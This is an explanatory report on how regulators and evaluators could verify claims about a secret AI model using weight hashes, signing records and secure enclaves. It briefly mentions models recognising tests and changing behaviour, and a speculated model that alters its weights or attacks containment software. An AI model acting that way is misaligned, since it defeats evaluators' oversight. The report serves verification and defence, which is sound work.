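# Verifying claims about an AI model without disclosing its weights

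## What an outside party may need to know about a secret model

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file and the matching code can run the model. Many leading developers keep the file secret and sell only the model's answers through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. Regulators, independent testers, customers and foreign governments may still need to know, for example, which model a developer is running, how it scores on a safety test, or whether the version on sale is the one that was tested. To verify claims about such things, they need evidence they can check without access to the weights.

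In high-stakes outside tests, one side has had to risk exposing its secrets, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind announcement (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, who may then see them before the next test, or the developer sends its weights to the evaluator and may lose control of the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it formally. P_M is the set of things the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same two sets for the evaluator. The problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M. The owner doesn't need the test questions themselves, but it does want assurance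 that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluation, which can mean reading the questions.

Our running example is Model M, which has one trillion weights of 8 bits each. The weights take up 10^12 bytes, about 1 terabyte, and fit on a portable drive. *Inference* is running M on a prompt to get an answer. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, sometimes only slightly, and so produces a different file.

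### Why weights and test questions are both secret

Training the most advanced commercial models costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and the weights hold most of what that money bought. Developers and governments also treat weights as a security matter, because someone who has them can fine-tune away the model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, and nobody can then withdraw the copy. Weights have leaked even after being shared only with trusted people. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recount how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

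Developers rarely give outsiders their models' weights. Evaluators with close ties to a developer sometimes get them for particular safety tests. But in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the Google pilot, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

Even if a model's weights stay secret, anyone with API access can copy some of its capabilities by training another model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Stealing the weights would give a thief all of the model's capabilities at once. In September 2026, three US agencies (CISA, the NSA and the FBI) warned that Chinese companies had sent millions of requests to American models and trained their own models on the answers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning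 capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory describes the extraction of billions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

Test questions lose their value if a model has seen them in training, because a good score may then show only memory. Evaluators call this contamination. It can happen by accident, when a prompt passes from a server log into the next training set. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which contamination inflated scores more in larger models. The second result suggests that contamination is a particular concern for a model the size of M. Some developers promise certain customers that they will not retain prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify the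 promise. Because of that doubt, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept the fully private set away from the API.

Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that test for knowledge of cyberattacks. And a developer that knows how a test works can prepare for it without seeing any of the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from cues such as speed and steering-wheel position, and ran their emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer would find this easier than Volkswagen did, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system throughout.

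### Four claims and what an API can show about them

The statement "We tested Model M and it is safe" combines several claims, each of which could be false on its own. All of them concern a *declared model*, meaning one whose existence and identity the developer has registered with the verifier. The table below does not address the separate problem of whether the developer is running other models in places it has not disclosed.

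| Claim | What it asserts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | This is Model M | The developer presents an older or specially prepared model under M's name |
| Property | M scores X on test T | M really took the test, but it had seen T in training, or the developer misreports the score |
| Deployment | M is what answers users | The evaluator tested M, and a cheaper model serves the public |
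| Continuity | M has not changed since the test | The developer fine-tunes M afterwards and keeps the name |

An API gives weak evidence of a model's identity. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of asking several openly available models what they were. The models named their family and maker, but answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A one-line hidden instruction could usually make Google's Gemma claim to be Meta's Llama. Statistical comparison of answers works better, but it requires reference answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes that the auditor has a reference copy on its own machine and can sample from it without limit. That is reasonable for an open model, but only the developer has a copy of M. *KBF* (2026) avoids the need for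 a local copy when the auditor is checking a reseller, by comparing the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API. This can show that the reseller is passing on the same model, but the auditor still has to trust the developer about which model the official API runs.

An API is more useful for the property claim, because the evaluator can run test T on the model and count the right answers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a score that the developer merely reports itself gives outsiders very little confidence. But the score from an API test applies only to whichever system answered that day, at the settings the developer chose, and the evaluator has to reveal its questions to the developer to get it. How much the score proves also depends on which result the developer wants. If T measures the ability to plan a cyberattack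 and the system succeeds, then the developer has some model with that ability. A failure shows much less, because the developer may have routed the questions to a weaker model, or the model may have recognised the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that leading models increasingly recognise tests and may change their behaviour when they do. This undermines tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do.

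A verifier can check which model is deployed by signing up for the API as an ordinary user, and this works tolerably well if the developer is honest. A dishonest developer can recognise known test questions and send only those to the real M. It can also mix answers from M with answers from another model. Cai and colleagues ran a standard statistical test against a service that answered partly from the advertised model and partly from a lower-precision copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test did no better than chance. They concluded that no software method then available was reliable against a determined provider. Their experiments used models of up to 72 billion weights, far smaller than M, but these tricks do not depend on size. This kind of check cannot be used on large deployments with no public API, such as a state's disinformation operation.

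The tested model and the deployed one may also differ for legitimate reasons. Evaluators who want to know the most a model could do ask for a version without safeguards, and Hurel and colleagues note that tests before release typically run on checkpoints, which are snapshots saved partway through development. The public gets neither version. Decisions about the deployed model then rely on scores from a different version, so somebody has to establish how the two are related.

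To check whether M has changed, a verifier can save its answers and ask the same questions a month later. But the answers can differ even if the weights are the same. Cai and colleagues switched off the deliberate randomness in two small models and sent 100 prompts both to their own copies and to several commercial services offering the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software. A mismatch therefore does not show that the weights changed. A close match is also inconclusive, because fine-tuning can alter behaviour on rare prompts that the verifier never thinks to send. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers could at least publish an arbitrary identifier for each version, which would reveal nothing about the model. This is a sensible first step, but the verifier would still need a way to confirm which weights an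 identifier refers to.

Deeper access would help with most of this. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access (prompts and answers), grey-box access (some internals, such as the probability the model gave to each token) and white-box access (weights, architecture, training data). Cai and colleagues found that token probabilities are the strongest evidence available to software checks, provided the auditor has a reference copy of the model. But outsiders can also use those probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture, and white-box access amounts to handing over the weights. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", but there is no agreement on how much access that means.

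### Prover, verifier and host

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes two terms from computer security. The *prover* makes a claim about its model, truthfully or not, and the *verifier* checks it. For example, the prover may be a company and the verifier may be an auditor. Under a treaty, the prover may be a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The *host* owns the machine on which the check runs. Trask and colleagues explain that the host matters so much because in theory it can read everything on its machine, and it can run one program while reporting that it ran another.

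When M's developer is both prover and host, as with an ordinary API, the weights are as safe as the developer's own security makes them. But the developer can read test T and decides what actually runs.

If the auditor hosts the model instead, the developer sends the terabyte of weights to the auditor's machine. The test set T stays private, and the auditor knows exactly which file produced the score. But the auditor now has the model M, and anyone who breaks into the auditor's network could copy it. The auditor also still can't verify the deployment claim, because this arrangement doesn't show what runs on the developer's servers.

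A neutral third-party host keeps each side's secrets from the other but can see both sides' secrets itself. Bucknall and colleagues expect political resistance to such an intermediary, since the developer would have to give up some control. Neutral hosts may also be scarce, as some of the companies that rent out suitable machines develop models themselves. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud it sat in, and supplied the service that signed and checked the report on what the hardware was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that using Google's service for this report increases the trust an evaluator has to place in Google. Much of the technical work on verification is an attempt to remove the host's two powers, so that it matters less who the host is.

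### Hash, signature and commitment

That work relies on standard cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value that a public procedure computes from a file. One common procedure gives 32 bytes, whether the file is a line of text or all of M. Changing even one bit of the file in practice changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file with the same hash.

A signer computes a *digital signature* from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the keyholder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. If M's developer signs the sentence "M scored 12% on T", the signature proves that the developer made the claim, but not that the claim is true.

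A *commitment* is a published value that binds the prover to particular weights without revealing them. A developer that registers a commitment to a model's weights in January cannot pass off other weights as that model's in June. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which the prover commits to its weights and to the intermediate results of a calculation. The verifier then picks a random path through the network and checks that the numbers along it are consistent. The scheme assumes that the commitment to the weights was correct, which is a large assumption for a secret model because the developer could have committed to the wrong file.

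Five techniques build on these tools or are meant to work without them. A weight hash lets a verifier tell whether two weight files are identical without seeing either, as long as the verifier can trust whoever computed the hashes. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that keeps its memory unreadable to the host and can produce a signed statement of the software it has loaded. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation on secret weights was correct, without revealing anything else about them. Recomputation means rerunning a logged request on the declared model to check whether it produces the logged answer. Fingerprinting looks for a pattern in a model's answers or internal activity that distinguishes it from other models, and the simplest form requires only API access.

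## Identifying a model by a hash of its weights

Two parties can compare weight files by their hashes only if they compute the hashes in exactly the same way, so they have to agree on the procedure in advance.

### From the weight file to a registered root

The parties first need to agree on exactly how to lay out the weights as bytes. A model's weights come in named arrays called tensors, and two programs may save the same tensors in different orders or file formats, which gives one model two hashes. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for settling disputes over a neural network's outputs, sorts the tensors by name, then hashes each tensor's bytes together with its number format, shape and layout in memory. The shape matters because the same twelve numbers can form a 3-by-4 table or a 2-by-6 one, and a model computes different things with each.

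M's developer could join the sorted tensors end to end and cut the result into chunks of 2^20 bytes, or about a megabyte. The full terabyte gives about 954,000 chunks. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, hashes each chunk together with its position number so that nobody can pass off one chunk as another.

The developer then combines the chunk hashes into a *Merkle tree* by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, is left. A change to any chunk changes the root. To show that C belongs to a file with four chunks, A to D, the developer provides C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the joint hash of A and B, and compares the final value with the registered root. The two hashes provided with C form an inclusion proof. M's 954,000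 chunks need a tree of depth 20, because a tree of depth 19 has room for only 2^19, or about 524,000. An inclusion proof for one chunk of M contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A plain hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. Nobody could guess a trillion weights that a developer trained from scratch, but M might be an open model in which the developer has retrained a few layers. An outsider could then download the open model, hash its chunks and compare the results with any of M's chunk hashes that become known. The matches would reveal which model M came from, and the mismatches would show which layers the developer had changed. Publishing only the root reveals less, but an outsider could still try every popular open model, with every publicly available modification, until one produced the same root.

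To prevent this, the developer hashes each chunk together with a secret random value, called a salt. The RFC Editor's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, an internet standard for signed digital credentials, also uses salts, because someone who sees part of a credential could otherwise guess the hidden fields and check the guesses against the hashes. Salting only the root would not be enough, because every inclusion proof reveals the hash of a neighbouring chunk. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) derives a separate random value for each item from a single secret key, so the owner has to store only the key. Salts don't allow the developer to switch models later, since it would have to find different weights and salts that give the same root. But two salted roots of the same file match only if the salts match too, so a machine that hashes the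 file again later needs the developer's key.

Finally, the developer signs the root and registers it with the verifier. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) add a random number from the inspecting side to each commitment. Nobody could have known that number in advance, so its presence shows that the prover made the commitment after the number was issued.

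### Checking chunks at random

The tree lets a verifier test a file without hashing all of it. The verifier picks chunks at random, and for each one the prover supplies the chunk, its salt and its inclusion proof. If a share f of the chunks differs from the registered version, each random chunk has a probability of 1 − f of passing. The probability that n random checks find at least one altered chunk is therefore:

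P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of M's chunks differ, 300 checks will find a difference about 95% of the time. The formula does not depend on file size, so 300 checks would work equally well on a model ten times larger. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese et al.) analyses the same kind of sampling for customers checking whether a storage company still has their files intact. In that paper, the customer never picks the same block twice, which makes detection slightly more likely than the formula gives.

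Small changes are much harder to find. If only ten of M's chunks differ, 300 checks will catch the change about 0.3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the verifier would need to check about a quarter of the file, or 95% of the file if only one chunk differs. Ateniese et al. also conclude that sampling alone is inadequate when the damage is small, and they add redundant data so that the owner can repair small losses. This helps a customer who is afraid of losing data, but it doesn't help M's verifier detect deliberate changes.

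Random checks are therefore suited to changes that affect much of the file. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the layers would probably alter nearly every chunk, so a few checks would reveal it. But a prover that expects sampling can confine its edits to ten chunks, which hold about ten million weights. Whenever a small edit could matter, the verifier should require a hash of the whole file. At 1 gigabyte per second this takes about 17 minutes, and several processors can share the work. Hashing the whole file can also reveal less about the weights, because a machine that both sides trust can do it and disclose only the root, whereas anyone who checks 300 chunks sees about 0.03% of M's weights.

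If the parties use sampling, the prover must not be able to predict which chunks the verifier will pick. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, discusses a similar problem with missile silos. A state that wants to show that some of its silos are empty could use a public random number generator to choose which ones to open to satellite view. The parties could choose chunks the same way.

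### What a matching hash does not show

Even if the hashes match, the developer may be keeping the registered file for inspections while its servers run something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing hashes of the weights and code at training, testing and deployment, but warns that the comparison is easier to fake without secure hardware. Secure enclaves are meant to prevent such substitutions by having the hardware hash what it loads.

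The right file may also be only part of what is running. An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights that a server combines with the main weights when the model runs. It can change M's behaviour considerably without altering the terabyte of weights on disk. A system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the user's text, can do the same, as can software that routes some requests to a different model. The developer could extend the hash to cover adapters, configuration files and serving code. But some settings change from one request to the next, so the parties would still have to decide which settings count as part of the model.

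A hash also doesn't show whether a model is safe. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the security engineer Mihai Maruseac says that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. He mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a checkpoint from which training then restarted. A developer that hashed the finished model would have registered the damaged weights as genuine.

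A regulator can attach its own findings to a commitment. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) describes a scheme in which a company commits to its model and then runs a joint computation with the regulator that keeps each side's inputs hidden from the other. The computation tests the model for a property such as fairness and confirms that the commitment refers to the same model. If both checks pass, the regulator signs the commitment, and the company can show it to users as evidence that a model with those particular weights passed the regulator's test.

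### When the hash changes but the behaviour does not

Flipping the last bit of one of M's trillion weights would change its hash, but users probably wouldn't notice any difference. *Quantization*, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, changes the file far more. At 4 bits per weight, M would shrink to about 500 gigabytes and its chunks would no longer match the registered ones, but it could still answer most questions in much the same way.

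The number of altered chunks is no better a measure of how much the model has changed. Flipping one unimportant bit in every chunk would change all 954,000 hashes but barely affect M's behaviour, while a careful edit to ten chunks might remove some of its safeguards.

A developer can escape a rule that applies only to "the model with root R" by changing one bit of the weights, which changes the root. Requiring a full round of tests for every new root would close this gap, but the developer would then have to repeat the tests after each routine repair. A workable rule therefore needs a record of how each version came from the one before.

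### Signing standards and version histories

The software industry has begun to build such records for downloadable models. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a signing tool, which Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) present in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. That June, OpenSSF published the tool's signature format as a separate specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, an OMS signature file lists the hash of every file in the model, including configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A single signature covers the whole list, so replacing any file invalidates the signature.

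According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. When a user uploads a model to Kaggle, the data-science platform creates a signature and verifies it on its own servers, Maruseac says in the OpenSSF podcast. Version 1.1 of the tool came out around October 2025, and version 1.2 was due soon when he spoke in July 2026. He described automatic signature checking by PyTorch and other model-loading software as future work.

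These systems are for people who have the model files and can hash them. M's verifier doesn't have the files, so the adoption of OMS is little evidence of how well hashing would work for a secret model. An agreement on secret models could still use OMS's file format and signing tools.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says that producers must sign every derived model, including fine-tuned and quantized versions. It also advises them to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. Linked signatures then form a history of the model. But each entry is still a claim by its signer, and CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to trust that signer less in future. This may deter a company that needs repeat customers, but it is a weaker deterrent for a government that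 could gain a lot from deceiving a rival once.

OpenSSF wants version 2 of its tool to store all the signed statements about a model in a single file, such as its test scores or a statement that it is a quantized copy of another model. One proposal puts each statement on its own line. Maruseac points out that somebody could then delete a line, which would be a serious flaw in a regulatory record if the deleted line recorded a failed test.

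A history can also include evidence of how a developer made each version. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes a hash tree that covers the starting weights, hashes of the training data and the details of the training procedure. A verifier can use the tree to check that the recorded steps turned an earlier network into a later one. A complete check uses all the training data, which M's developer would probably also want to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a more modest use for a secure history, which could show that the released model is the tested one with only a small number of changes.

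### How an agreement could register updates

Perry and Zhukov's warhead register is a possible template. Whenever a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner commits to a record with eleven fields and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the update follows the treaty's rules. The other side can later challenge a record and ask to see particular fields, along with an inclusion proof for each. One field in each record holds the root of the previous record, so neither side can rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain.

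A similar record for M could contain the new root, the previous root, the type of change, the date and the evaluator's signature. The rules could then depend on the type of change. For quantization, the parties could agree on the exact procedure in advance, and a machine they both trust could apply it to the registered weights and check that the result has the new root. Fine-tuning is harder to confirm this way, because repeating it on different hardware may not give exactly the same weights. The agreement could instead require new tests before release.

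Some updates will be too urgent to wait for the usual checks. Perry and Zhukov give the example of a Russian train carrying a warhead. The treaty requires the journey to take between 72 and 80 hours, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia cannot prove that it followed the rules, so it marks the record as an exception and explains what happened. The United States then accepts the explanation or refers the matter to a joint commission. An AI developer could likewise release an urgent security fix, register it as an exception and have the new version tested afterwards.

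Rival states may also distrust each other's hash functions. Perry and Zhukov solve this by running an American function and a Russian one on the same data and joining the two results, so that a forger has to find a collision in both at once. This would double an inclusion proof for M to 1,280 bytes. Joining the results protects against substitution more reliably than it protects secrecy, because a weakness in either function could still leak information about the input. Philippe and colleagues refer to more elaborate combinations that preserve each security property as long as one of the functions has it.

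The warhead scheme is still a proposal, although its creators showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. It relies on conditions that may not hold for AI developers. Perry and Zhukov expect states to keep accurate warhead databases because an error could cause them to lose track of a weapon, and satellites may expose a false entry. A developer runs no comparable risk by leaving a model off the register, and a copy of M fits on a portable drive that no satellite could see.

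## How a secure enclave proves what it is running

A registered root identifies M's weight file, but the verifier also needs evidence that a particular machine has loaded that file and is running it with the agreed software. The host could fake such evidence, so a secure enclave has the processor sign a statement of what is loaded. Producing and checking this signed statement is called *attestation*.

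Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program, which programmers had to adapt to run inside the enclave. Two newer designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attestable Builds* that existing software can run in these virtual machines with little or no change. The hypervisor, the host software that controls the virtual machine, can still pause or stop it but cannot see inside it.

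### From the chip factory to a signed report

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

An AMD chip derives its signing key from the burned-in secret and the version numbers of four low-level components, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. Three are firmware, the software built into the chip's security processor, and the fourth is microcode, which controls how the main processor carries out instructions. Updating any of them produces a new key with its own certificate. A chip with old, vulnerable firmware therefore can't be passed off as up to date, and a verifier can reject any version below a chosen minimum.

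Intel's TDX reaches the same result in more steps. As *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes, a small Intel program in its own enclave creates the key that signs reports. Another Intel enclave signs that key with one derived from the chip's secrets, and Intel's certificate service certifies the chip.

When the host starts a virtual machine, the chip generates a random key and encrypts everything the virtual machine keeps in memory. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that the hypervisor has to call an Intel-signed program, the TDX module, to set up the enclave. The TDX module has the hardware generate the key without revealing it to the hypervisor. Someone who copied the contents of the memory chips should get only encrypted data. The key disappears when the virtual machine stops.

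The chip also needs a record of what the enclave is running. A *measurement* is a hash of a piece of software, taken as it loads. The TDX module measures the enclave's firmware, the firmware measures the operating system before starting it, and the operating system measures the programs that will test M. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, TDX has one register for the enclave's initial state and four for whatever loads later. Software cannot overwrite those four registers. It can only extend them:

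R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here H is a hash function, m is the measurement of the new component, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. A malicious program that loads late can't restore the register to a trusted value, because it would have to find an m that hashes to that value.

To request a report, the verifier sends the enclave a random number (a nonce). The chip signs a report that contains the nonce, the measurements and the firmware versions. Without the nonce, the host could replay an old report from when the machine was running the expected software.

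The host could also run the honest enclave on one machine, get a genuine report from it, and present that report from a second machine running different software. To prevent this, the enclave generates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in the report. The verifier uses this public key to set up an encrypted connection. Only the enclave has the private key, so only the software described in the report can read what the verifier sends.

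The verifier checks the certificates, the nonce and the measurements, and sends its data only if all of them are correct. Cloud customers can already do this. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* gives the commands for requesting a report with a random nonce and checking that its certificates trace back to AMD.

These measurements cover software, but M's weights are data that the developer sends to the enclave after it starts. To connect a test score to M, the measured software has to hash the terabyte of weights with the developer's salts and compare the resulting root with the registered one. It could then sign the root and the score together, using the private key matching the public key in the report.

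### Adding GPUs to the enclave

M needs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of a large model's arithmetic. A GPU must hold the weights unencrypted in its own memory to compute with them. But a CPU enclave treats a GPU as an untrusted device by default, and the host can monitor the PCIe connection between them. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200.

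*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how this mode operates on an H100, based on intercepted communications between the GPU and the CPU. The GPU has its own factory-set key and accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. When the GPU starts, its firmware and the NVIDIA driver inside the CPU enclave agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also blocks most of the routes the host would normally use to read its memory and settings.

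Software in the CPU enclave then checks the GPU much as an outside verifier checks the CPU. It follows the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any have been revoked. Next it obtains a signed report with 64 records of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Programs can use the GPU only if the check succeeds. The CPU's report identifies the software that did the checking, so an outside verifier that trusts this software can also rely on the GPU.

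The GPU still cannot read the CPU enclave's memory directly. The driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, which the host can see. The GPU copies the encrypted data and decrypts it in its own protected memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that both ends keep a message counter, so decryption fails if the host replays an old message. A newer protocol, TDISP, will let a GPU and a CPU that both support it exchange data without the bounce buffer.

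Gu and colleagues found several small leaks. They read about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control area, and 1,042 still returned values with confidential mode on. NVIDIA hasn't published what those locations do. The contents of commands were encrypted, but their headers were not. A host could watch the headers to see when commands ran, and might be able to make the GPU repeat or skip some. The researchers did not report recovering any weights or prompts. However, weights and prompts pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, and the researchers could only infer how CUDA protects them because important parts of it are closed-source.

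### Knowing which software a measurement refers to

An evaluator can use a measurement to confirm that an enclave is running a specific program, but not to learn what the program does. If the host supplies only the compiled program, the evaluator can't easily tell whether that program copies the test questions to the developer. Source code is much easier to inspect, but the evaluator needs proof that the measured program was compiled from it.

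In 2020, attackers exploited this gap by breaking into a server that the software company SolarWinds used to compile its products and adding malicious code to its updates. Hugenroth and colleagues note that the source code did not change, so nobody could have found the attack by reading it. An enclave would have measured the malicious program correctly, and anyone who took the company's published hash as the reference would have accepted it.

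A *reproducible build* lets anyone check that a measurement matches the published source, because compiling that source always produces the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement. The evaluator can run this check itself or rely on someone else to do it. Trask and colleagues point out that a single independent rebuilder who publishes a different result is enough to expose a substitution.

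Making software reproducible takes a lot of work. Compilers often add timestamps or folder names to the finished program, and every component that the program depends on must be reproducible too. The makers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce their first fully reproducible system image. Some steps cannot be reproduced, such as adding a digital signature partway through a build, because most signatures depend on a secret key and a random number. For a similar reason, outsiders could not reproduce the exact operating system builds used in the 2026 Google pilot.

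Hugenroth and colleagues propose *attestable builds* as an alternative. An enclave downloads the source code, records its hash and compiles it in isolation. The hardware then signs a statement that links the source to the finished program. In their tests, this added 42 seconds at the start and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with stricter isolation. The method also works for closed-source software. M's developer could show its inference code only to an auditor and still prove to the evaluator that the program came from the code the auditor read. The evaluator would have to trust the auditor and the maker of the chip that ran the build.

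Even when the evaluator knows the source code, the software may be unsafe, so both sides have to approve what it does with their secrets. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, which would let an administrator change the code after the chip had signed its report. Enclave software must therefore omit remote login and restrict any other function that could send data out or change the program.

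Hugenroth and colleagues warn that attestation in current virtual-machine enclaves stops once the machine has started. The start-up measurement doesn't change if a running program later alters its own memory. This casts doubt on a speculation by Trask and colleagues that an enclave could help contain a highly capable model during a test. They write that if the model altered its weights or its surroundings, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. Halting the machine would require extra software that keeps checking for such changes, which the model might also attack.

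### The trusted computing base

The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the enclave's guarantees to hold. For a test of M on NVIDIA GPUs it would include the following:

| Part | What it contains | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Circuits, microcode, security firmware, the maker's attestation software | Version numbers and signatures, but they cannot rebuild the microcode or the secure processor's firmware |
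| GPU | Circuits and the firmware of several control processors | Measurements against NVIDIA's reference values, but most of the code is closed |
| GPU software | Drivers and CUDA | The source of some drivers, but not of important parts of CUDA |
| Virtual machine | Firmware, operating system, container software | Everything, if the builds are reproducible |
| Test software | Code that runs M, asks the questions and computes the score | Whatever the two sides agree to show each other |
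| Makers' signing systems | Keys and services that issue certificates and reference values | Signatures, but not how well the makers protect the keys |

The host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators are not on the list. This is the main benefit of an enclave, since in an ordinary data centre all of them could read M's weights.

Trask and colleagues argue that the closed CPU firmware is less of a concern than it seems because every customer with the same hardware gets the same firmware, so a host can't use it to target a particular evaluator. This is a good argument about dishonest hosts, but sharing the same firmware doesn't protect against a flaw that affects every chip. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies from 2022 to 2026 that examined or attacked the security of SEV-SNP and TDX. Chip makers fix many such flaws through updates, so a verifier should raise the minimum firmware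 version it accepts whenever a serious flaw becomes public.

### The assumption about the chip maker

Even if every part of the trusted computing base works as intended, the guarantee depends on a further assumption. **It holds if the host and the chip maker do not collude and the chip's keys stay secret.**

Collusion between the chip maker and the host would defeat attestation because the chip maker decides which keys count as genuine. It could issue a certificate for a key that the host keeps on an ordinary computer. The host could then sign a report with any measurements it liked, the verifier's nonce, and a public key of its own. The report would pass every check, and the evaluator would send its questions straight to the host. The developer could lose M's weights in the same way.

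Even without collusion, anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge reports in that chip's name until the maker revoked its certificate. A thief might also target the maker's records. *SinClave* (2023) explains that for SGX, Intel generates a secret for each chip at its own facility, and its provisioning service keeps a copy to identify the chip later.

A test of M would depend on neither the CPU maker (Intel or AMD) nor the GPU maker (NVIDIA) colluding with the host. If NVIDIA helped the host pass off a fake GPU as genuine, an honest CPU enclave would send the weights to the fake GPU.

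Trask and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when a cloud provider and a chip maker have little to gain from cheating a customer together. A chip maker caught doing so would also risk its other confidential-computing sales. The assumption is harder to accept when one government has power over both companies. NVIDIA's confidential mode is also not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which matters if the host is a state with a well-equipped laboratory.

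Using enclaves from several chip makers can make a score more reliable, but it also puts the secrets at greater risk. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build in enclaves from different vendors and comparing the results, so that the user needs only one of the vendors to be honest. An evaluator could likewise run test T on M in both an Intel and an AMD enclave, and a false score would go unnoticed only if both enclaves produced it. But each enclave would hold M's weights and the test questions, so a breach of either would expose them.

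### What confidential computing costs

Encryption slows a model down, and a large slowdown would discourage developers from using enclaves for anything beyond occasional tests. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this slowdown in June 2026 on a single host with eight B200s and Intel TDX. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and off, using the same GPUs and disks. Inference lost about 1 to 3% of its speed with well-tuned software and 30 to 40% with stock settings. Training on eight GPUs took about 10 to 13% longer.

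Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. NVIDIA, which has a similar interest, reports inference at up to 98% of normal speed. Still, Asad and Grunseid publish both their good and bad results and describe the settings behind each, so others can repeat the tests.

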